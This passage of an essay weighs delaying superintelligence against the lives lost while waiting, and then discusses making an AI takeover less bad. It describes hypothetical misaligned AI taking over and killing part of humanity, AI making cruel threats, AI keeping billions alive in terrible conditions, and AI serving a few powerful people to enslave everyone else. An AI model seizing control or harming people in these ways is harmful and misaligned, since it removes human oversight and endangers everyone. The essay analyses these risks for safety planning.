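Suppose all these people agree that the delay would lower the chance of takeover by 8 points, from 20 to 12 percent. Those in the first, third and fourth rows should support the delay, and those in the second and fifth should oppose it. More research on the chance of takeover wouldn't settle their disagreement.

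### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats everyone's death alike, but a delay mostly deprives old and sick people of their chance of a cure, while a takeover could kill people of any age. Barnett cites figures that put a typical 25-year-old American man's chance of dying in the next 20 years at only about 4.3 percent. If AI medicine added just a few years to people's lives, a child killed in a takeover would lose far more years than an 85-year-old who missed the cure. If it added centuries, the two would lose almost the same amount.

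It also assumes that superintelligence is the only way to get the benefits and that everyone would receive them. Ordinary research, or AI systems designed only for medicine, might extend people's lives during the delay. Bostrom agrees that a major advance against ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile, although one critic pointed out that he never estimates how likely such an advance is. If only rich people could afford the new treatments, most people would lose much less from a delay.

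A pause might not reduce the risk, either. Bostrom warns that developers could move to less careful countries, or that computing power could build up during the pause and lead to a sudden jump when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. And some outcomes could be worse for living people than death. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried most about AI that obeys a few powerful people and lets them keep everyone else in servitude for ever. That could happen without misaligned AI, so reducing the risk of AI takeover wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

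In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A surgeon risks only the life of a patient who has agreed to the operation, whereas an AI company would be risking the lives of billions of people who might refuse, even if superintelligence raised their life expectancy. Responding to a similar objection, Bostrom said that working out the consequences can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it.

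### Preparing for alignment to fail

When the three claims are separated, people can also work on making an AI takeover less bad. Anyone who thinks every takeover would kill everyone and destroy all value has no reason to care what kind of misaligned AI takes over.

Some of this work could save lives. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of takeover and a takeover would kill half of humanity. If developers could make AI systems more inclined to spare people, so that a takeover would kill 40 percent instead, they would save 3 percent of the world's population on average, about as many people as now die every four years.

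Other work would try to make AI a better successor. Suppose again that the chance of takeover is 30 percent, and that an AI-run future would be worth 20 percent as much as a human-run one. Raising that value to 30 percent would do as much good as lowering the chance of takeover by almost 4 percentage points. Preventing futures full of suffering could do even more good, because those would be worse than an empty universe.

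Developers could test whether a model makes cruel threats or seems to want others to suffer, and try to train this out even if they can't give it every aim they want. They could also look for ways to control AI workers without anything like pain, which might reduce the danger that Sotala and Gloor describe. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that people who can't align AI with human values still have a duty to make it good at building peaceful coalitions, because it may one day meet other civilisations.

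Nobody has shown that any of this would work. Soares doubts that developers could easily make an AI care even slightly about people, and making it kind to other minds may be just as hard. Removing one dangerous trait could be easier than giving a system a full set of good values, but developers who had lost control of an AI's aims might not be able to remove even that trait reliably.

Partial success could also do harm. An AI that learned to keep people alive but not to care how they lived might keep billions in terrible conditions for as long as it could. A researcher who mainly wanted to save lives might consider this better than extinction, while one who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would wish the AI had never learned to value human survival.
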